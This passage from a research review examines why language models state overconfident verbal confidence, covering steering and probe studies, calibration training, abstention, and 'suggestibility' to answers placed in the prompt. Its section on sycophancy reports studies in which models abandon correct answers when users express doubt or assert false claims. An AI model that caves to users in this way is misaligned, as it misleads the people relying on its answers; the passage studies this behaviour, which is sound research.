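More recently, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked models how confident they were of solving a problem, without asking for the solution. Qwen2.5-7B averaged between 59% and 67% before instruction tuning, depending on the question set, and 88% after it. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from between 19% and 52% to 88%. The tuned Mistral 7B averaged 63%, within the range of its untuned version. These figures are rough, because the untuned Llama's average on TriviaQA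 is 48% in one results table and 24% in another, both without steering. They suggest that tuning raised stated confidence in two of the three families, but don't show which part of the tuning was responsible.

### Where the number comes from

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each token it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer reads and adds to. The main components are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process the information at a single token. Information can't flow from later tokens to earlier ones.

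This one-way flow makes it possible to test when a model computes its confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes a prompt that contains a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. The model processes the line break before the request, so any confidence signal there must have formed before the model was asked for one. The paper calls this cached retrieval, because the model stores the signal and uses it later. The alternative is that the model works out its confidence only when it reaches the request.

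The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and TriviaQA. In one, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations for low-confidence answers from its average activations for high-confidence answers. They then steered the model by adding the resulting vector to its activations. Adding the vector at the line break raised stated confidence, and adding the opposite vector lowered it. The effect was largest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, just before the rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

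The researchers also copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. Copying between two high-confidence questions had a much smaller effect, so the drop didn't come only from disturbing the model.

Researchers traced how the signal travels from the answer to the confidence rating by stopping some tokens from attending to others. When the final colon couldn't attend to the question or the answer, the rating's first token changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test. It changed in about 21% of cases when the colon couldn't attend to the line break, and in about 20% when the line break couldn't attend to the answer. The latter effect occurred in earlier layers, so the signal seems to pass from the answer to the line break and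 then to the rating.

This is causal evidence for one route among several. Most ratings kept the same first token after each cut. With a longer prompt that listed ten confidence classes, cutting the link between the colon and the line break had no effect, possibly because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. The general pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some exceptions, in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

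To find out what the stored signal contains, the researchers trained probes, which are simple statistical models that predict something from a network's activations. The line-break activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on the answer's token probabilities. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than how probable the answer's words were. This part of the evidence is correlational, and the probes also predicted confidence from activations at tokens where steering had no effect.

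The additional information doesn't make stated confidence a better guide to errors than token probability. Token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.71 for the stated confidence class. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar gap in the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, where entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its token probabilities, is more informative than the stated number.

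Gemma 3 27B's confidence ratings also weren't almost all near the maximum, and its calibration error was 0.12. The study explains how a model with fairly useful confidence produces its ratings, but not why small models state 95% or higher confidence in almost every answer.

### Information that doesn't reach the number

Miao and Ungar looked for information about accuracy inside models that is missing from their stated confidence. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured the share that were right. They trained a linear probe to predict this success rate from the model's activations at the end of the question, before it started to answer. In the untuned Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with the success rate at 0.80. Another linear probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

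A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activations, so its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions $u$ and $v$ agree:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so a change along the accuracy direction would have almost no effect on the confidence probe's output.

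On its own, this is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. Miao and Ungar therefore ran a stronger test. They removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence and retrained the accuracy probe, which kept 72% to 96% of its predictive power, depending on the layer. When they removed the ten accuracy directions instead, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99%. The two signals are mostly but not entirely separate, though this result, like all probe results, is correlational.

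The causal evidence comes from steering. On mathematics problems, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45%, which steering raised to 86% or lowered to 18%. Steering vectors taken from untuned models also worked on the tuned versions. They could lower Qwen's average from 88% to 39%, so post-training hadn't removed the mechanism for stating low confidence.

Miao and Ungar then combined the two methods, using the probe to estimate the success rate for each question and steering the model to state roughly that number. Calibration error on the mathematics problems fell from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral, and from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama. They conclude that overconfidence is a "readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

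The probe results show that the activations contain information about accuracy. But the improved scores came from a probe that Miao and Ungar had trained on graded answers, and steering only made the model write the probe's estimate. A researcher could report that estimate without steering the model. Because the probe uses activations from before the model answers, it can identify questions that the model usually gets wrong but can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

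*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gives some further support to the faulty-readout explanation. Llama 3 8B gave high stated confidence to right answers and many wrong ones. Calibration training moved errors to low confidence instead of lowering every score equally, and the paper attributes this to a change in how the later layers turn activations into a stated number.

### Components that raise the number

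In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of factual questions. The models answered each question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

Just before the model wrote its rating, Zhao and colleagues read its logits, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities. They measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers as

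$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} z_c,$$

where $z_c$ is the logit for the first token of the number $c$, $H$ is a set of six numbers from 70 to 99, and $L$ is a set of six from 0 to 30. A larger gap means a stronger preference for high confidence.

Zhao and colleagues then took wrong answers that the model had given with high confidence and replaced each with the correct answer, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. In some cases the gap grew, as one would hope. In others it shrank sharply, so the model became less confident when the answer was right. They used only the cases where the gap shrank sharply to find the components responsible.

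The researchers estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the gap. A small part of the network accounted for most of it. In Qwen, the 3,000 most important connections were less than 0.6% of the total, and removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of the gap on the two question sets tested this way. Most of the important components were MLP blocks in the last third of the network. In Llama, two attention heads near the middle also mattered. Many of the same components were important for all three question sets, which suggests that they aren't tied to one kind of question.

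Steering these components changed the stated confidence on all questions, including those the model got right. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things with Wikipedia pages, calibration error fell from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama and from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen. It fell less on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama and from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen. The same approach worked on a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This is good causal evidence that the components raise stated confidence.

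It is less clear that steering makes the numbers more useful. Zhao and colleagues report calibration error and the Brier score, but not AUROC. Qwen got 62.5% of the MMLU questions right, so stating 62.5% confidence every time would give a Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. The best score with steering was a worse 0.263. On NQOpen, a set of questions people had typed into Google, Qwen got about a fifth right, and steering gives a Brier score of about 0.16, the same as stating a constant confidence. In all four comparisons, steering also had a higher calibration error than Platt scaling, a standard way of adjusting confidence scores after the model has produced them. Zhao and colleagues present their method as a way to study the cause of overconfidence, not as the best way to correct it.

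Zhao and colleagues ran a follow-up test to find out what these components respond to. Qwen2.5-3B had answered "architect" to a PopQA question about Henry Feilden's occupation. They replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", then with "political leader", "priest" and "board game". They did the same for other questions and averaged the results.

| Replacement | Example | Change in the gap |
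|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another wording of it | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The model was confident in the answer it had given and much less confident in any replacement, true or false. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the number depends on the answer the model has committed to, but hardly on whether that answer is true. (Models often give extra confidence to their own answers, which matters for the suggestibility explanation.)

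The test covered only one model and one question set, using cases chosen because the correct answer lowered confidence. In the opposite cases, where the correct answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. The finding explains one kind of confident error, but probably not all of them.

### Does stated confidence depend on the answer?

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, give what looks like a conflicting explanation. They argue that models are overconfident because their stated confidence is almost independent of the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded how the probabilities of the possible confidence ratings changed from one answer to another. To compare two such distributions, $P$ and $Q$, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

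$$D(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \log\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \log\frac{Q_c}{M_c}, \qquad M_c = \frac{P_c + Q_c}{2}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. It was close to 0 for many pairs of answers, and Seo and colleagues counted anything up to 0.1 as similar. This is a causal test because they changed the answer and kept the question the same. Their evidence from attention weights and gradients is correlational, but it also suggests that the answer had little influence.

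The divergence results are less decisive than they look. If a model gives every answer the top rating, the divergence is always 0, so a low value may result from the ceiling instead of explaining it. The 0.1 limit also allows noticeable differences in ratings. For example, a model might give one answer a 90% chance of a 9 and a 10% chance of a 5, and another answer a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of a 5. The average ratings are 8.6 and 7.4, but the divergence is only 0.06 with natural logarithms, or 0.09 in base 2.

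The studies also changed the answer in different ways:

| Study | Models | Change to the answer | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* | Gemma 3 27B | Replaced the answer's activations with averages, in high-confidence cases | Fell to the lowest class |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Replaced the model's wrong answer with a true or false one, in selected cases | Preference for high numbers fell sharply |
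| Seo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Compared answers the model had sampled | Often changed little |

A model's stated confidence may depend on whether it would readily give the answer itself, which could explain all three results. The model would give similar ratings to all the answers it samples, including wrong ones, because it readily gives each of them. It would give a lower rating to an answer it didn't produce, such as "board game", and might do the same for the correct answer if it wouldn't have produced it. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence also depends on how a supplied answer is written, which fits this explanation better than one in which the answer makes no difference.

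The strict claim that confidence is independent of the answer can't be right for Qwen2.5-3B or Gemma 3 27B. The other studies are compatible with a weaker claim, that confidence varies little among answers the model treats as plausible. Zhao and colleagues cite *ADVICE* as agreeing with them, but confidence can depend heavily on the answer without depending on whether the answer is true. To test the account properly, researchers would need to compare one model's confidence in answers it samples often, rarely and never, with true and false examples of each.

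Seo and colleagues also trained models to make their confidence depend more on the answer. They started with 4,000 TriviaQA questions and kept those the model got right. For each one, they paired the correct answer with a wrong answer sampled from the same model. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the model's distributions over confidence ratings for the right and wrong answers, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average confidences, training minimizes

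$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \max\bigl(0, \delta_1 - D(P_+, P_-)\bigr) + \max\bigl(0, \delta_2 - (\mu_+ - \mu_-)\bigr) + \bigl|1 - (\mu_+ + \mu_-)\bigr|.$$

The first term preserves the model's ability to answer questions. The second makes the two distributions differ by at least $\delta_1$, and the third makes the right answer's average confidence higher by at least $\delta_2$. The last term pushes the sum of the two averages toward 1.

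The table gives calibration error followed by AUROC on TriviaQA. ConfTuner is an earlier training method that minimizes a version of the Brier score.

| Model | No training | Told to consider its answer | ADVICE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.169 / 0.562 | 0.121 / 0.597 | 0.104 / 0.770 | 0.052 / 0.663 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.328 / 0.516 | 0.276 / 0.528 | 0.145 / 0.747 | 0.081 / 0.803 |
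| Gemma 2 9B | 0.219 / 0.527 | 0.214 / 0.539 | 0.062 / 0.774 | 0.057 / 0.827 |

ADVICE improved calibration and discrimination. On MMLU, which the training didn't include, it raised Llama's AUROC from 0.508 to 0.692. Prompting the model to consider its answer had little effect on AUROC.

These gains don't prove that the models were overconfident mainly because they ignored their own answers. The training also showed the model which answers were right, and that could make its confidence more accurate by itself. ConfTuner, which has no term that compares two answers to the same question, had a higher AUROC than ADVICE for Mistral and Gemma.

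### Confidence and the choice to abstain

Information that is missing from a model's stated confidence might still affect its behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, from March 2026, tests this by letting models decline to answer. The researchers converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion.

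The models first had to choose one of four answers. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and, in a separate prompt, the model's stated confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The models abstained more often on questions where their earlier confidence had been low. Confidence had roughly ten times as much effect on abstention as the other factors the researchers tested, including the question's topic and how easily a search could find relevant information.

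Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. It was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The evidence so far is correlational, but it links the confidence a model states to what the model does, even when that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

The causal test used only Gemma 3 27B. The researchers built a steering vector from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases, all with correct answers, so that the vector wouldn't simply separate right from wrong. The model abstained less when steered towards high confidence and more when steered towards low confidence. But the researchers defined confidence here as the difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the vector may partly represent a preference for answering over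 abstaining, which would make the result less surprising.

In the last phase, all four models were told to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. How often they abstained changed with the threshold. This shows that instructions can alter how a model uses its confidence, but not that the confidence is accurate.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering might help a model notice mistakes. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, the stated confidence of reasoning models followed the true probability more closely than that of other models. The models also differed in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the difference. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) cites three studies from 2025 in which reasoning gave more precise confidence estimates on difficult tasks. In one of them, by Yoon and colleagues, the model finishes reasoning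 and answers, then assesses its reasoning on a ten-point scale, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026).

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found the opposite on a different task. They gave models statements from reports by the UN's climate panel and asked them to guess whether the experts had expressed low, medium, high or very high confidence in each. When they let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, its guesses became more overconfident, and its accuracy, which never exceeded 45%, stopped improving beyond a modest reasoning budget. They changed only that budget, so the longer reasoning caused the added overconfidence for this model on this task.

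However, guessing the experts' confidence is a different task from judging one's own answers. A model could overestimate how sure climate scientists are and still give lower confidence to its own doubtful trivia answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose to 88% when it could search the web, and Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that models need information more than longer reasoning. But the reports are public and print the confidence level after each statement, so the model could have found the answers by searching.

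Miao and Ungar also report that reasoning harms a model's confidence ratings, an effect they call "reasoning contamination". They compared a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating with one that also asked for a solution. In the untuned Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the internal directions for confidence and accuracy was as high as 0.26 with the first prompt and as low as −0.63 with the second.

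The experiment doesn't test the effect of reasoning very well. In the second prompt, Miao and Ungar told the model to give its confidence before solving the problem. They measured the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the instruction to solve the problem may have changed those activations, but the reasoning couldn't have. A better experiment would use the same model and the same factual questions, vary how long the model reasons, and compare its confidence in its right and wrong answers.

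## What is suggestibility, and how is it measured?

Wang and Stengel-Eskin define suggestibility as a rise in a model's confidence in a claim because the claim appears in its prompt. When researchers ask a model how confident it is in an answer, they usually have to include the answer in the prompt, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin suspect that this alone can raise the score. They expect suggestibility mainly on topics the model has little information about, because it then has nothing to weigh against the claim.

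Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the example of the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan. A model that doesn't know when he was born might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. These numbers are hypothetical. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Wang and Stengel-Eskin use 90% for each year instead.

### Why two confidences of 60% conflict

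Kang was born in only one year, so the probabilities of the two claims can't add up to more than 1, but here they add up to 1.2. A model that did this regularly would also be badly calibrated. If it gave 60% to two different birth years for each of 100 actors, at most 100 of the 200 claims could be true, so its 60% claims would be right no more than half the time.

However, Wang and Stengel-Eskin think this behaviour "may not be strictly irrational", because each prompt contains different information. The rule about adding up to 1 applies to probabilities based on the same evidence. It doesn't limit this sum:

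$$P(\text{1980} \mid \text{prompt names 1980}) + P(\text{1990} \mid \text{prompt names 1990}).$$

If 60% of the birth years people mention in such prompts are correct, a model that knows nothing about Kang could reasonably assign 60% probability to whichever year the prompt mentions.

This defence depends on where the claim came from. A date that a user copied from an encyclopedia is probably right, so its appearance in the prompt is evidence. In tests of suggestibility, the model itself usually generated the candidate answers, so putting one in a prompt adds no information about the actor. But the model cannot detect this from the prompt. For trivia questions, Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe the claim only as "a candidate answer". For biographies, in their prompt for stated confidence, they describe it as found in a passage about the person, which is a slightly better reason to believe it.

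### Earlier tests of copying from the prompt

Wang and Stengel-Eskin take the idea of suggestibility from two papers published in 2024. In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Yadkori and colleagues repeat a candidate answer in the prompt and measure how its probability changes. If the probability rises sharply, the model probably had little knowledge of its own about the question.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a similar test to separate two kinds of uncertainty about the next token. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct ending, so a model's uncertainty about it is epistemic, meaning that the model lacks a fact. The text "Vänern is" could continue in many ways, so the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that even a model that knew everything about the lake would be unsure which comes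 next.

Their In-Context Learning Test looks for epistemic uncertainty in four steps:

1. Give the model some text and record its most probable next tokens.
2. For each of these tokens, build a new prompt with the original text, the token, a marker for the start of a new document, and the original text again.
3. Run each new prompt and compute the entropy (the spread) of the model's next-token probabilities, $H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$.
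4. Keep the lowest entropy from all the new prompts. If it is low, classify the uncertainty as epistemic.

The last step is based on the idea that a model lacking a fact will tend to copy the token it has just seen, while a model that knows several continuations are possible will not. Ahdritz and colleagues describe this as measuring how "suggestible" the model is.

They first showed that a model can learn to copy answers from its prompt selectively. They trained a small model on invented questions, some with a fixed answer and some with an answer drawn at random each time. Each question began with a marker showing which kind it was. When the prompt already contained the question with an answer, the model raised its probability for that answer only if the question was marked as having a fixed answer, whether or not the answer in the prompt was right. Copying had been a good strategy during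 training, because the prompt sometimes included the same question with its correct answer.

The results on real text were weaker. To check the classifications, Ahdritz and colleagues ran the same text through a much larger model from the same family. If the larger model was nearly certain of the next token, they treated the smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic. The copying test reached an AUROC of 0.71 for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 0.61 for one with about 30 billion parameters, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the smaller model's original entropy. Probes trained on the model's activations scored above 0.9, though on an easier, class-balanced version of the task, similar to the one used for the copying test.

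The test failed on the Pythia models, with an AUROC of about 0.54, because they repeated almost anything in the prompt. Removing the document marker also made the test fail on LLaMA. How readily a model copies therefore depends on its training and the layout of the prompt, as well as its knowledge. The models in this test were also predicting the next token, not rating their confidence in an answer.

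Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured the influence of the prompt in another way. They put many different sentences before the same question, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz", and recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed. For a question $q$, the susceptibility score is

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c) \sum_a p(a \mid c, q) \log \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)},$$

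where $c$ is a sentence placed before the question, $a$ is an answer, and $p(a \mid q)$ is the answer's average probability over all the sentences. The score is 0 if the added sentences make no difference. In a close study of one Pythia model, Du and colleagues found lower scores for people, places and other things that appeared more often in its training data. This supports the idea that models rely more on the prompt when a topic is unfamiliar, although these sentences asserted a claim, whereas a request for confidence only asks about one.

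### Total confidence on right and wrong answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested suggestibility by adding up a model's confidence in competing answers. They gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 TriviaQA questions and collected ten candidate answers to each with beam search, which builds several high-probability answers at once. They then computed P(True) for each candidate in a separate prompt, because a model that sees all the candidates together can choose numbers that add up to 1.

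Some candidates overlap, and counting the same answer twice would inflate the sum. Total confidence therefore includes two weights:

$$T = f(c_0) + \sum_{c} f(c)\, w_{\text{unique}}(c)\, w_{\text{contra}}(c).$$

Here $c_0$ is the model's main answer, $f$ is its confidence in a claim, and the sum runs over the distractors. The first weight is lower for a distractor that repeats another distractor, and the second is lower for one that doesn't contradict the main answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin estimate both weights with the same small model they use to match sampled answers.

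One question was what Carla kept in her cello case in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights*. The reference answer was a machine gun, and Qwen3-8B's main answer was "a gun".

| Candidate | P(True) | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| A gun | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A set of keys | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 |
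| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The total was 5.91. The pickles and the gherkins count for about half each because they are nearly the same answer, and "a secret weapon" counts for almost nothing because a gun is a weapon. The model gave only 12% to the honey and 1% to the binoculars, but it was almost certain of several answers that can't all be right.

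Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared the totals for questions the model got right with those for questions it got wrong, using wrong answers as a rough sign that it lacked knowledge. They considered three possibilities. A suggestible model would accept many candidates when it lacked the answer, so its totals would be higher when it was wrong. A model that could detect when it lacked the answer would have totals near 1 when it was right and near 0 when it was wrong. A misinformed model, which was highly confident in its wrong answers, would have similar totals in both cases.

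The totals had a higher mean and median on questions the model answered wrongly, as the suggestibility hypothesis predicts. But many of these totals were near 0, so on some questions the model's low confidence seemed to reflect its lack of knowledge. The higher mean came partly from a long tail of questions on which it accepted many candidates.

Many totals for right answers were also above 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that some right answers were educated guesses, so the model could be suggestible on those questions too. Overlap that the weights missed could also have raised some totals.

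They found the same pattern with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA and with facts from generated biographies, using ten distractors as well as the main answer. The pattern is not limited to small models or to trivia.

These experiments link high totals to wrong answers, but they don't directly measure a rise in confidence. Measuring a rise would require a score from before the model saw the claim, and total confidence includes only scores from afterwards. A total well above 1 shows that the scores are incoherent, but a general tendency to answer "Yes" could also produce such a total.

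The format of a claim can also affect the total. Qwen3-8B had written that the actress Kalki Koechlin played Nandini in the film *Chandni Chowk to China*. It gave 7% to the distractor that she played Chandni, but 100% to the same sentence with stray asterisks added. The total was 1.48. It would have been about 1.01 without the asterisked version, so nearly all the apparent suggestibility in this case came from a formatting error.

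### A mufti's years in office

The most extreme example Wang and Stengel-Eskin give is a SimpleQA question about how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of the Republic of Tunisia, a senior Islamic legal office. The correct answer is 3. GPT-4.1 answered 2, and when they asked it for other possible answers, it listed the remaining numbers from 1 to 10.

They then asked for its stated confidence in each number separately. It gave 80% to 5 and to 10, and 100% to each of the other eight. The plain sum is

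$$8 \times 1.00 + 2 \times 0.80 = 9.6,$$

and the weights reduce it slightly, to 9.56. At most one of the numbers can be right, so a coherent total would be no higher than 1. The model gave 100% to the correct answer, but also to seven wrong ones.

P(True) gave a less extreme result on the same question. With a different method of generating candidates, GPT-4.1's main answer was 17 years and the total was 6.19. The main answer scored 85%, while 3 years and 11 years each scored 90%. The scores were much lower for 12 years (22%) and 22 years (12%). "Two years" scored 62%, compared with a stated confidence of 100% for "2". Far too many answers still scored high, but P(True) distinguished between some of them. Wang and Stengel-Eskin chose this question as an illustration, so its totals may not be typical.

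### How suggestibility differs from sycophancy

In a test of suggestibility, the user asks whether a candidate answer is correct without taking a side, and "No" is as acceptable a reply as "Yes". Sycophancy, by contrast, is a model's tendency to give in to a user's beliefs, wishes or doubts.

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models give in to doubt. Ten models answered classification questions, and each answer was then challenged with a follow-up such as "Are you sure?". On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The follow-up didn't mention another answer, so a rival claim in the prompt can't explain the changes.

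Wang and Stengel-Eskin nevertheless see a connection. A user who asks again probably doubts the answer, so the repeated question is evidence that the answer may be wrong. They think a model trained to follow users' preferences may also accept a user's claim because it can't refute it. Lack of knowledge seems to matter too, since all ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones.

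Two studies found that models were more suggestible when their confidence was lower, though the evidence is correlational. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that models with lower initial confidence were easier to talk out of their answers over several rounds of persuasion. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that, on less certain facts, models were more likely to follow a conflicting claim in the prompt when their confidence was low. Even Gemini, which gave the top confidence rating 91% of the time, showed a weak correlation. But when the prompt emphasized the model's own knowledge, Claude often followed the conflicting claim with high confidence.

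In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that sycophancy about facts is largely an excessive form of a useful ability, revising an answer in response to new information. They took multiple-choice questions that two GPT-5.6 and two Claude 5 models had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but they followed an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than either. When the user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

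To test whether approval-seeking explains why models adopt a user's false claim, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The models adopted the claim about as often in both cases. Approval-seeking is therefore probably not the main reason, at least when the model is told that its score depends only on being correct.

Shapira and colleagues also found that models that were more resistant to users' suggestions were more resistant to good evidence. In a comparison that included questions the models had first got wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted suggestions from the user 21% of the time and from a reliable source 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.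 This is causal evidence that sycophancy and accepting such corrections rely partly on the same mechanisms.

Suggestibility may involve some of these mechanisms, but the experiments don't test that directly. They measured changes of answer, not confidence, and every added claim was presented with someone's endorsement. The main tests also used questions the models could already answer, where suggestibility should be weakest. A more direct test would present the same claim as the user's belief, as an expert's view and as an unattributed candidate answer, and compare the model's confidence in it in each case, on both familiar and unfamiliar topics.

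The word "suggestibility" comes from psychology, where it refers to people, especially young children, changing their memories to match what others suggest. But reading a prompt doesn't change a language model's weights. A person persuaded that Kang was born in 1980 might later reject 1990 because it conflicts with that memory. A model that gets the two dates in separate prompts has no record of the first when it judges the second, so it can accept both.

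## Does suggestibility cause the confidence ceiling?

Suggestibility probably raises some confidence scores, but nobody has shown that it causes the ceiling. It could do so only if reading an answer on an unfamiliar topic raised the model's confidence in that answer to about the level it has in right answers on familiar topics. Scores would then be high whether or not the model knew the fact.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's total-confidence experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it, because they didn't vary the model's knowledge or measure its confidence before presenting each claim.

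Two of the three instruction-tuned models that Miao and Ungar tested also reported high confidence before attempting a problem. Suggestibility can't explain those scores, because the models had no answer to read. It might explain the ceiling in the small models that Cacioli tested, which rated answers they had just written, because a written answer becomes part of the text that the model reads.

### A lean towards "Yes"

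Totals far above 1 could also come from a general tendency to favour "Yes", or from a model mixing one fixed prior, or starting estimate, into all its probability judgements.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found signs of such a prior in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They asked about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rainy and cold weather in England. In separate prompts, the models gave probabilities for each event and for combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B". Zhu and Griffiths then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero, for example

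$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

The results were positive when the sum had more plus signs than minus signs, and they grew with the number of extra plus signs. Larger models were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human probability judgement. It assumes a coherent underlying probability $\theta$, from which the judge draws $N$ samples and combines them with a prior centred on 50%. If $\beta$ is the strength of the prior, the average judgement is

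$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With many samples the judgement is close to $\theta$, and with no samples it is 0.5. Each judgement includes the term $\beta/(N+2\beta)$, so a sum that adds one more judgement than it subtracts is too high by that amount.

The same formula can be applied to competing answers to a factual question. For $K$ answers whose underlying probabilities add up to 1, the expected total is

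$$\frac{N + K\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With ten answers and $\beta = 1$, the total is 1.08 for $N = 100$, 3 for $N = 2$, and 5 for $N = 0$. If $N$ is smaller on unfamiliar topics, totals will be higher on questions the model gets wrong, which is what Wang and Stengel-Eskin found. A prior can therefore produce this correlation without suggestibility.

But a prior centred on 50% can't explain their most extreme cases. It allows a total of at most 5 for ten answers, and the total for the James Bond question was 5.91. A prior that leaned towards "Yes" could produce such totals, but it should raise the score of every claim on unfamiliar topics. Yet Qwen3-8B gave low scores to two of the ten candidates on the James Bond question.

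*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven newer frontier models and found that violations of the law of total probability persisted on particular items and were a sign of error. This is some evidence against a lean of equal strength on every question, but not against a prior that has more influence on unfamiliar questions.

Asking the model about both a claim and its opposite would help separate these explanations. With a prior centred on 50%, the two scores still add up to 1 on average, whereas with a lean towards "Yes" they add up to more than 1, even if the claim is absurd. Suggestibility also predicts a sum above 1, but mainly on unfamiliar topics, so this test alone can't distinguish it from a "Yes" prior that has more influence on those topics. To tell them apart, a researcher would also need to know whether reading the claim changed the model's estimate.

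### Plausible wrong answers

A model's stated confidence might measure how well an answer fits the question. For example, a model could rate "a bomb" highly just because a Bond character might hide one in a cello case. If several answers fit equally well, the model would rate them all highly.

Kim and Kang tested whether suggestibility causes the confidence ceiling by choosing the answers that models rated. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets: TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and part of MMLU. The prompt asked for a guess and the probability that it was correct, but Kim and Kang filled in the guess and let the model write only the probability. For plausible wrong answers, they used mistakes that another model had made on the same question or, when they had none, the correct answer to a different question.

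| Answer that the model rated | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Its own, when right | 91.3% |
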